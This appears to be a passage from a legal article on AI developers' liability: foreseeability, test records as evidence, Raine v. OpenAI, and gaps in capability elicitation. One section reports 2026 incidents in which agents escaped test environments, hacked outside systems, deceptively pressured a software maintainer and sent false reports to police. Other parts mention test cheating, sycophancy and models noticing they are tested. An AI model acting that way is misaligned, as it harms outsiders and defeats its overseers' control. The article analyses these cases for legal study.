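At trial, the two sides would describe the same event differently. The owner's lawyer would say that a customer used a model that was good at hacking to hack, and that hacking damages property. The developer's lawyer would say that a customer built software to run the model in a loop, made several hundred attempts, found a way into a refrigeration controller and spoiled a consignment of vaccines. Almost anybody could have foreseen the event as the owner's lawyer describes it, but nobody could have foreseen the sequence the developer's lawyer describes. Abungu expects plaintiffs in lawsuits over AI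 agents to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to concentrate on the particular chain of events.

Witt and Savige (2023), in *Foreseeability Conventions*, describe more than a century of complaints that a court can call virtually any consequence foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how it recounts the events. They think courts manage this problem with shared conventions that settle how general the account should be.

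*Foreseeability Conventions* uses the *Kinsman Transit* litigation as a leading example. In 1959 a ship broke loose on an icy river in Buffalo, hit a second ship, and drifted with it into a bridge that the operators had failed to raise in time. The ships and ice dammed the river, which flooded property along its banks. Although the sequence was bizarre, Judge Henry Friendly upheld liability for the flooding because the damage was of the same general sort as one would expect from a loose ship and came from the same physical forces. In a second decision, in 1968, the court refused to compensate two companies for extra costs caused by the blocked river. The warehouse owner would rely on the first decision and argue that the danger of a break-in is that an intruder takes control of whatever the computer controls.

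How general the description should be also depends on who is deciding. In *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf*, Cardi (2011) surveyed how courts in every US jurisdiction handle duty, the element that judges decide. According to Abungu's summary, state courts divide almost equally among those that emphasise the foreseeability of the harm, of harm to this plaintiff, of the risk, or foreseeability in general. Most examine the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Others ask whether the injury belongs to a class of risks that the conduct created, but often examine the details to decide whether it does. Only a few consistently ask whether the conduct created some general range of harm. Courts in at least 36 jurisdictions also treat public policy as a central factor.

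The warehouse developer would prefer a judge who examines the details, because if that judge finds this particular loss unforeseeable, the case ends before a jury hears about the thirty exercises. According to Abungu, Kentucky's courts moved to a more categorical approach in 2013, mainly because judges had been too quick to grant defendants summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Otherwise, little has changed since Cardi's survey.

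### The argument for broad categories

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, also proposes a broad reading of foreseeability within negligence. In Abungu's account, Weil would hold a developer liable at the proximate-cause stage if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. According to Abungu, Herbosch (2025) takes a similar position in *Liability for AI Agents*, requiring only that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Herbosch thinks tort law needs only targeted refinements to deal with AI agents.

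Herbosch also divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer, who puts the system to use. The more a deployer knows about the system's limits, the more care it should have to take, which gives the developer a reason to share what it knows. This makes sense for a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool, but it does little to stop a deployer who wants to cause harm, because a detailed account of what the model can do would help such a person.

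Abungu would change the law at the duty stage. Some states, such as Oregon, already presume that a duty exists, and Abungu would leave their law alone. Others, such as Iowa and Nebraska, allow policy reasons to defeat the presumption, and Abungu would reserve those for extraordinary situations, such as a threat to national security. The main reform concerns states such as New York, where judges examine the details. They would instead recognise a broad category of foreseeable harm, consisting of any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. (A misaligned system pursues something other than what people intended.)

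In Abungu's example, an agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly gives a cardiac patient low priority, and the patient dies. Currently, in a state like New York, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular error, and the case might end there. Under the reform, the case would continue to the questions of breach and proximate cause, where the jury would consider the details and the developer could still win.

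Abungu justifies this with what the article calls abstraction choices. An engineer designing a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. AI developers similarly specify what a model should achieve and let training determine how. They could use methods that are easier to inspect, such as simple decision trees, but they choose large neural networks because these perform better. Abungu argues that because developers accepted unpredictability to get better performance, they should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defence.

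Abungu considers several objections. One is that systems this complex are inherently opaque, but Abungu replies that developers chose the complexity. Another is that developers spend heavily on research into how their models work. Abungu regards this research as belated and secondary to performance. A third is that the whole industry uses the same methods, but courts have often held that an industry's customs fall short of reasonable care.

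The first reply is the least convincing. No simple decision tree can hold a conversation or write a large program, so for many of these products the only real alternative is not to build them. The argument also applies better to malfunctions than to misuse. The customer who attacked the warehouse got what they wanted from the model, and its opacity did not contribute to the loss.

The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a different objection: people can't take precautions against harms they can't foresee, so liability for those harms won't make anyone more careful. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, that compensating injured people is worthwhile in itself, and that developers might respond with general precautions such as more transparent models.

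### Who is in a position to foresee the harm?

Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that common sense is a poor guide to how AI systems will behave. The law of foreseeability grew out of shared experience of how people behave, and AI systems often behave in ways that people would not. Many dangers will therefore come to light only if developers look for them. Yet developers currently have the least incentive to look, because a developer that avoids studying its model can later say truthfully that it had no idea what would happen.

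Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that AI should not be used where its decisions could well harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of its model's behaviour, having independent testers try the model on a representative sample of its actual uses, and releasing data and code that others can check. New uses of a vetted model would go through a review. The warehouse developer's original test would have failed the requirement for representative uses because it took place in a chat window, and many customers connect models to tools.

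Rane suggests that courts decide whether an AI system's behaviour was reasonably foreseeable by asking whether unpredictable behaviour could lead to serious harm in that use, and whether a human could override an unreasonable decision. These questions suit Rane's two worked examples, a self-driving car and a hiring tool. But in the warehouse case, the human in charge was the attacker, so an override would have helped only if someone else controlled it, such as an employee of the developer who could close the customer's account.

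### Two test results

In a hypothetical test, a model uses a command line to try to reach the most valuable server in a simulated office network. The testers have removed the model's safeguards, and nobody is defending the network. The model succeeds in seven of ten attempts.

This result puts the developer on notice that its model can gain unauthorised access to a network with little human help. Stolen data, ransom demands and disabled systems are common consequences of such access, and a jury could readily find them foreseeable. The developer still doesn't know how many customers would attempt an attack, whether the released version would refuse to help, or how well the model would perform against defenders. It is also unclear whether the result gives notice of physical damage, because the simulated network contained no refrigeration units. A court that reasoned as Friendly did might still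 find such damage foreseeable, since computers control a great deal of machinery. A stricter court might hold that the test gave notice of lost data but not of spoiled vaccines.

In another invented test, fifty people with no scientific training try to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure that has five stages. Half use the model, and the other half use only a search engine. The model users get three stages right on average, the others get one, and nobody gets all five right.

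This test has a comparison group, so it measures how much the model adds, which the network test did not. The developer has notice that its model takes novices further than a search engine would. Breach depends on severity as well as likelihood, so even a small chance of mass casualties could justify expensive precautions. But the developer doesn't know whether any novice could finish the plan, obtain the materials or do the work by hand. The result gives clearer notice of a smaller harm, which a developer thinking only about terrorism might miss. Somebody who gets three stages right and two wrong could easily injure themselves or their neighbours.

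A developer can also learn of a danger from other developers' reports. As Ramakrishnan recounts, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were on the verge of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of its models had reached that threshold. After that, a competitor could hardly claim that nobody had imagined the danger, although it might still have had good reason to think its own model was less capable.

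The table applies each approach to a lawsuit that might follow:

| Approach | Network test; a customer later spoils the vaccines | Novice test; a botched attempt later injures neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chain of events | Unforeseeable, because no test involved refrigeration | Unforeseeable, because nobody could predict that particular mistake |
| Weil and Herbosch | Foreseeable if the category is damage from computer break-ins | Foreseeable if the category is injury from dangerous laboratory work |
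| Abungu | Outside the proposal, which covers only personal injury | Probably outside the proposal, because a model that only answers questions is not an autonomous agent |
| Rane | Serious harm was possible, and only the developer had a reason to intervene | Serious harm was possible, and nobody could withdraw the advice once the novice had it |

Abungu's category is very broad, but neither lawsuit clearly falls within it. Under Weil's and Herbosch's approach, the outcome depends on which category the court chooses. For example, "damage from computer break-ins" includes the vaccines, but "theft of data" does not. A court could start with the developer's own description of what it was testing for, written before there was a lawsuit to influence it, but developers would then have a reason to describe their tests narrowly.

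### What developers have argued in court

Some scholars worry that unpredictability will leave nobody responsible. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses this "responsibility gap", Andreas Matthias's 2004 term for cases where a manufacturer cannot foresee what a learning machine will do. Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) observes that AI companies often claim they can't know how an algorithm arrived at a harmful decision.

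Developers seem to have avoided taking that argument to its conclusion in court. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer sued over an injury from a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour had pleaded that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each developer, including OpenAI in *Raine v. OpenAI*, said instead that it had taken reasonable precautions.

The other argument would be risky, because a jury might conclude that a developer that couldn't predict or control its model should not have released it. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that defended a release by saying it couldn't reduce the danger would invite punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a defendant. A 2025 California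 statute also bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

Ramakrishnan's finding comes from the first few years of litigation, and many of the cases concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. It is weaker evidence of what a developer would plead after a customer used its model in a cyberattack. The developer could then admit that it knew what the model could do but deny that it had any reason to expect the crime.

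## When do test records show that a developer knew?

Suppose the warehouse developer's files contain more than its system card. A week before release, a red team gave the model a command line, watched it solve twenty-five of the forty exercises, and wrote a four-page report. The head of safety read the report and asked for another month of testing. The chief executive refused because a competitor was about to launch a similar model. When the warehouse owner sues, it has only the published card, in which the developer reported that the model solved three of the forty exercises and gave attackers little help.

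### How a test result reaches a jury

The card is the easiest record to use. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, but they allow a party's own statements when its opponent offers them. The owner can therefore put the card before the jury. A developer that wants to prove that the model was a poor hacker will usually need a witness who ran the tests, and the owner's lawyer can ask that witness why nobody gave the model a command line.

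The developer may also be able to use its test logs as evidence, under the hearsay exception for records that a business makes routinely as events happen. A report that it writes with a lawsuit in mind is less likely to qualify. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to let a railway rely on its engine driver's statement about a crossing accident, because such statements were useful mainly for litigation, not for running trains.

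The red-team report would come out in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The owner can also ask for transcripts of the model's runs, drafts of the card and messages about the launch date. If an early draft of the card included the score of twenty-five and somebody deleted it, the deletion is evidence that the company knew the score and preferred not to publish it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, warns that a defendant may win on the legal questions and still face extensive discovery into its internal testing and risk assessments.

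A record that one plaintiff obtains may also help others. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen complaints, eight of them from state attorneys general. A court can issue a protective order to keep trade secrets out of public view, but the opposing lawyers normally still see them.

Most jurors will need an expert to explain the results. Federal judges exclude experts whose methods are unreliable, and in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) the Supreme Court suggested that they consider, among other factors, a method's error rate and whether specialists generally accept it. California's judges also screen experts, under somewhat different rules. Elicitation would meet the *Daubert* factors only in part. An expert can calculate how much of a score might be due to chance, but nobody has established how often tests miss an ability because the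 set-up was too weak to draw it out.

To rerun the tests, the expert needs the same version of the model and a record of the original prompts, tools and budget. Suppose the expert uses scaffolding published a year after release, and the model solves thirty-eight exercises. This shows what the model can do now, but it is poor evidence of what the developer could have learned before release unless the expert can show that similar methods were available then.

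### What the developer can withhold

Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications in which a company seeks legal advice, but not the facts in them. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court let a company withhold what its employees had told its lawyers, but noted that the government was free to question those employees. If the red team had described its results in an email to the company's lawyer, the owner might never see the email but could still ask the red team how many exercises the model solved.

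A separate rule protects documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. Data-breach cases are a reasonable guide to how courts might apply this rule to AI testing. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm commissioned a report from Mandiant, a security company that already worked for the bank. A federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over the report because the bank would have wanted a similar one for business reasons anyway. After hackers stole Target's customer data in 2013, the company ran one investigation for ordinary business purposes and another to inform its lawyers. In 2015, a court largely protected the documents from the second investigation.

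A developer tests a model before release to decide whether and how to release it, and copying a lawyer into the messages doesn't change that business purpose. The developer has a better claim to protection for an investigation that its lawyers order after the break-in.

The owner generally can't prove carelessness by showing that the developer strengthened its safeguards after the attack, because courts don't want to discourage repairs. The owner can use the new safeguards for other purposes, such as showing that they were feasible if the developer denies it. Many courts also admit a company's analysis of what went wrong, even when they exclude evidence of the repair. California doesn't apply the exclusion to strict product liability.

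### A card, a report and an objection

Each of the developer's three records is good evidence of something different:

| Record | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published system card | The company had the reported result by the date of publication | What the company left out, and whether the test was any good |
| Internal red-team report | Particular people saw the model do a particular thing, in a known set-up, before release | Whether anyone with authority read it, and how likely customers were to get the same result |
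| Overruled objection | A decision-maker heard a concern and went ahead | Whether the concern was correct, and what reasons the decision-maker had |

A card that fully describes a danger and the safeguards the developer adopted in response is evidence of care as well as of knowledge. In the warehouse case, though, the card and the red-team report contradict each other. The developer would have to explain why it told customers about the three exercises and not about the twenty-five.

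The owner can use the head of safety's objection to show that the chief executive was warned, without proving that the objection was right. It isn't hearsay when used for that purpose. The objection gives notice of the danger if it describes the danger, as in "The model solves twenty-five exercises with a command line, and customers will have one." If the only message is "We need another month," the chief executive has notice that the tests are incomplete, but the plaintiff still has to show what another month would have revealed.

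Statements by former employees are harder to use. Federal courts treat an employee's remarks about their work as the company's own only if the employee made them while still employed there. California is stricter, and generally requires that the employee had authority to speak for the company on the subject. A former researcher can still testify about what they saw.

How often staff object also matters. Suppose a company launched twenty models, two of which caused serious harm, and staff asked for more time before fifteen of the launches, including both harmful ones. Of the launches that drew an objection, 13% ended in serious harm, compared with 10% of all launches, so the chief executive could learn very little from an objection. If staff had objected to only three launches, including both harmful ones, the figure would be 67%. A lawyer who shows the jury only one ignored warning leaves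 out how often staff objected, which the jury needs to know to judge the warning. Some warnings are serious enough to act on even if staff object often, particularly if they describe a specific danger and an easy remedy.

### Why disregarding a known risk costs more

In California, a plaintiff can win punitive damages by proving malice, oppression or fraud with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than negligence requires. Malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. State courts have read this to require that the defendant was aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. Constructive knowledge is therefore not enough. A developer that should have found a danger but didn't may be negligent, but it has not consciously disregarded that danger.

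In the best-known example, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a Ford Pinto's fuel tank ruptured in a crash and the car caught fire. The driver died, and a thirteen-year-old passenger was severely burned. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and inexpensive changes would have made it safer. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. A California appeals court upheld the reduced award.

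One reason for punitive damages is that compensation alone may not be enough to make a developer take precautions. The developer with weak safeguards in the earlier example could prevent $3 million in losses a year by spending $1 million on monitoring its customers. If only one victim in four can trace an attack to the model and sue, the developer would expect monitoring to save it only $750,000 in compensation, less than the monitoring costs. The prospect of punitive damages could make monitoring worth paying for.

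California also requires a plaintiff who wants punitive damages from a company to connect the misconduct to an officer, a director or a managing agent. The overruled objection is therefore more dangerous to the warehouse developer than the red-team report, which might never have left the safety team. The refusal proves that the chief executive knew at least that the head of safety was worried. But if the chief executive had replied that customers could have the model without command-line access until the tests were complete, the exchange would be evidence of care.

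### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running the model GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they plead strict product liability and negligence, among other claims, and seek punitive damages for conscious disregard of young users' safety. No court has yet accepted or rejected their allegations about OpenAI's testing.

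The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the date to 13 May, the day before Google was due to present a new model. They allege that OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, a figure they attribute to "reports", and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They also quote an unnamed employee who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

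Other plaintiffs have made the same allegations, including in the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Repetition doesn't corroborate them if the plaintiffs all rely on the same press coverage. Discovery could replace the coverage with calendars, test logs and any messages between Altman and the safety staff. Those records might show that the schedule left the tests incomplete, but the Raines also need evidence that OpenAI knew, or should have known, how GPT-4o would behave with a vulnerable teenager over hundreds of messages.

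The Raines base their argument partly on the system card for a later model, GPT-5, which OpenAI published in August 2025. According to them, the card suggests that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o on single prompts, where it scored 100% in the self-harm instructions category. When OpenAI tested it on conversations with several exchanges, the score fell to 73.5%. They conclude that the company tested GPT-4o almost entirely in a setting where it looked safe, although OpenAI had designed it for long conversations.

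Some of that fall could occur even if the model behaved no worse late in a conversation than at the start. Suppose that each answer has a 1% chance of being unsafe, and that a conversation fails if any answer in it is unsafe. A conversation of thirty answers would then pass about 74% of the time (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74), while the same model would have a 37% chance of a perfect score on a test of 100 single prompts. These figures are invented, and the two sets of prompts may also have differed in difficulty. But the example suggests that the old test could have measured single answers accurately and still been a bad guide to conversations, which is how people use the product.

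On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a post that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. The Raines call this an admission of knowledge. It probably is one, but OpenAI did not say when it learned this. The Raines plead that OpenAI either discovered the problem in the shortened tests and released the model anyway, or learned of it in the following months. The first would be strong evidence for punitive damages over the decision to launch. The second would instead support the claim that OpenAI should have warned users or changed the model before April 2025.

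The Raines also point to records from after the launch, alleging that OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. These flags concern one user, so they are more specific than any test result. But a flag that no employee saw is weak evidence that an executive consciously disregarded the danger, and better evidence that OpenAI could have detected it and had not arranged for anyone to respond. Specific knowledge is also at issue in a Florida suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

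OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied causing Adam's death, said he had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a report carried by 1001rss, says OpenAI also told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release and that the claims were barred by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats.

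The two accounts of the testing could both be true. If the tests consisted of single prompts, GPT-4o may have passed every test OpenAI gave it within a week. The court would need to know what the tests contained, who chose them, and whether anyone had proposed testing longer conversations.

*Raine* is still at an early stage. In February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and stayed them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases. On 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

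*Raine* depends more on GPT-4o's propensity than on its capability. GPT-4o could plainly write the messages in the chat logs, so testing it with better scaffolding or testing a helpful-only version would add little evidence. The useful test would put the released version, with its safeguards on, through long conversations like those of a distressed teenager and count how often it did the wrong thing.

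### The update that testers thought was "slightly off"

Two weeks after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update within days and then published an account of what it had missed. The account is unusually informative about what a developer's staff can notice without recognising it as a danger.

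According to OpenAI, its standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o for some time, but the tests the company used to approve a release did not include a specific one for it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, and later called that the wrong decision.

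Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the account and comments by OpenAI staff as an indication that the company released the update prematurely. That may be right, but a court would have to separate what OpenAI knew before release from the meaning those facts acquired afterwards. OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a possible problem, that it wasn't measuring sycophancy for releases, and that some testers were uneasy, but it had no report that the update was dangerously sycophantic. This looks more like evidence of constructive knowledge than of conscious disregard. Whether it was negligent not to test for sycophancy is a separate question.

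The timing also limits how plaintiffs can use OpenAI's statements. The Raines quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the late April update, which Adam never used. The statement may still help to show that the company's methods tended to miss this kind of behaviour.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In the warehouse case, a customer decided to break in. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems though nobody had told them to, sometimes while their developers or other testers were evaluating them. With no criminal customer involved, the developer can't blame an intervening crime. The dispute is more likely to be about whether the developer had reason to expect the agent to do this.

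Four nonprofits allege in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed in November 2026, that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI, found a way to the internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this until days later. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (ABC News, 2026) also reports that an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own that month, and links to coverage of GPT-5.6 Sol and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

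The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident in July while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and deceptively pressured the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

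The table lists these events alongside what earlier tests had found. The dates in the last two rows are those of the news reports that the nonprofits cite, so the conduct may have taken place earlier.

| Date | Earlier warning | What happened | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, OpenAI | In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffolding | Agents allegedly left protected environments and hacked an outside platform | In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, had exceeded its authorisation in 48% of cases in one test, and GPT-6 Astra in none |
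| July 2026, UK AI Security Institute | In April, the earlier Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network | Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project | In October, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" |
| 23 September 2026, OpenAI | The July incidents | An agent allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library, and an agent gained access to an Australian government health database | By December, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems |
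| 12 and 25 October 2026, Anthropic | The July incidents | A model allegedly gave the Philadelphia police a false report, and a model got past a paywall to Georgia's vote-count data | By December, Anthropic had made a similar disclosure |

The disclosures in the last column come from a December 2026 Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Citing news coverage, the nonprofits also allege that several companies were investigating thousands of further events, which they describe as autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control. That description covers acts that vary widely in seriousness. A false tip to the police does a different kind of harm from a break-in, and reading data behind a paywall may harm only the seller.

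METR's June result is the only one in the table that both concerns GPT-5.6 Sol and clearly came before the July incident. It was a warning about propensity, because the model had broken the rules of its tests to get a better score. A plaintiff would argue that a model that ignores limits inside a test may also ignore the limits of the test environment. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a task is very different from attacking a stranger. A court would have to choose how generally to describe the risk, as it would in the warehouse case.

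The 48% figure would be much better evidence if OpenAI had it before the July incident, but the company published it in September. If it designed the test in response to the incident, the result can't show what it knew beforehand. If somebody at the company ran the test in June and saw a similar figure, that would be close to a direct warning. Only the date in the test log would distinguish these cases.

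The April result for Claude Mythos Preview was a different kind of warning. It showed that Anthropic's models were becoming capable of breaking into networks, but the model had been assigned to break in, so the result provided little evidence that a later model would act against people who had nothing to do with a test. Anthropic also wasn't running the test in July. If the software project had been damaged, its maintainer would have had an obvious claim that the institute should have restricted the model's internet access, as well as any claim against the developer.

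The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked no less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. A developer that had only asked its model about right and wrong could have recorded reassuring answers and learned little about how the model would act. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

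After July, both companies had more reason to foresee attacks by their agents. The landlord in *Kline* was liable because it knew of earlier assaults in its building, and a developer whose agents have already attacked one outsider can hardly call the next attack unforeseeable. How much this matters for the later incidents depends on their dates. What OpenAI learned in July cannot show that it should have foreseen an agent entering the Australian database in June.

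Juries may find it hard to keep to that order of events. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the same tendency in a 1995 experiment about a flood. Among participants who decided beforehand whether a city should pay for a precaution, 24% thought it should. Among those who learned that the flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent not to pay, although the judge had instructed them to ignore hindsight. Jurors in an AI case could at least see the earlier test results in the order the developer received them, along with the warnings about harms that never happened.

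### The suit to stop frontier development

Four nonprofits compiled the list of incidents: Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. On 12 November 2026, they filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. ABC News reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

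The nonprofits rely heavily on statements by the companies and their leaders. They quote Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". They also quote a securities filing from the week of the lawsuit, in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. From these statements and the recent incidents, the nonprofits argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems.

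These statements vary a good deal as evidence of what a developer knew. Altman made his prediction years before OpenAI had a commercial language model, so it can't describe one. Amodei's estimate concerns the future of AI as a whole. Both show that the speaker took a broad category of danger seriously, but neither shows that a particular model had failed a particular test. The securities filing is more useful, because Anthropic wrote it about its own business and had a legal duty not to mislead investors. The incidents themselves are the strongest evidence of what current models do, though a court would still need to establish what happened in each.

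The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, not for negligence. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including the development of artificial general intelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. According to ABC News, they argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. This is close to the wording of California's definition of a nuisance.

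This law makes the plaintiffs' task easier in some ways. They don't have to prove that a company should have foreseen a particular person's injury, and they are asking for an order about future conduct, so recent test results matter even if nobody had them when earlier models came out. But private plaintiffs can't recover damages under it, and they can sue only if they have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, though that case involved a dispute with an insurer, not an attempt to halt part of an industry.

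The companies did not immediately comment to ABC News, and Bot Mutiny reported on 13 November that none had filed a response. OpenAI might answer the claim about control with its September result, in which GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorisation. The nonprofits could then demand the test logs to find out how many times OpenAI had run the test and what the model could reach during it.

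## How much do evaluations miss when elicitation is weak?

A court can use a test log to see how hard a developer looked for a dangerous ability. To judge whether the developer looked hard enough, the court also needs some idea of how much a weak search misses. In the warehouse case, the score rose from three exercises to twenty-five once the red team supplied a command line, but those figures are invented. Researchers have measured real elicitation gaps since 2023, with results ranging from a fraction of a percentage point to a sevenfold difference in the length of task a model can complete.

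### The first measurements

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, such as tools, better prompts and scaffolding. To compare results from studies that used different tests, they converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a new prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 50%. If a model without the prompt would need five times as much training compute to score 50%, the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

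Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Toolformer, for instance, was a fairly small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about twenty times as much computation to train. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as Toolformer's original training. Asking a model to think step by step required no training, though each answer then took about ten times as much computation to produce.

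Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had limited confidence in any single figure. Many of the gains were also narrow. For example, a calculator does little for a model's knowledge of biology. The baseline was often a model with no help, so the figures are a reasonable guide to what a tester misses by typing questions into a bare model, but less useful for a tester who already uses tools and sensible prompts.

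METR's evaluation protocol recommended adding a safety margin to a model's results, to allow for whatever later fine-tuning and scaffolding might unlock. In 2024, METR followed it with a short research report on how large the margin should be. According to PulseAugur, an automated digest of AI research, METR found that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 after its initial training had raised its performance as an agent by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's attempts to go further with new prompts and tools produced smaller gains, which were not statistically significant.

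A developer that tested GPT-4 before this work and released it afterwards without retesting would therefore have badly understated its capabilities. A developer that tested the finished version with ordinary tools would probably have missed much less. How much less is uncertain, because a small study can easily fail to detect a gain of a few points. In March 2024, Eli and Joel tried to predict such gains for risk assessments in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, and admitted that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork. Evaluators at that time had good reason to add a margin but very little guidance on how large it should be.

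### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

If a model does better after fine-tuning, the training may have drawn out an ability it already had or taught it something new. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues studied this by limiting how many of a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, could change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance difference between the untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

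If the untuned model scored 40% and the fully tuned one 80%, changing a hundred parameters could raise the score to as much as 60%, and changing tens of thousands would raise it to about 78%. Changes this small can't hold much new knowledge, which suggests that the model already had most of the ability. But the untuned model had only been through its initial training and had not yet been taught to follow instructions. Some of the gap may have closed because tuning taught it what kind of answer the test required, and a released chat model would probably show a smaller gap.

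*Bits That Count* (2026) measures how much generalisable information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. Drawing out an existing ability takes far less information than teaching a comparable new one, and in many cases a single example unlocks a large part of the model's best performance. Evaluators can therefore use this measure to tell whether fine-tuning drew out an ability or taught it. A customer who lacks the expertise to teach a model an ability might still unlock an existing one with a handful of examples.

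### OpenAI's attack on its own model

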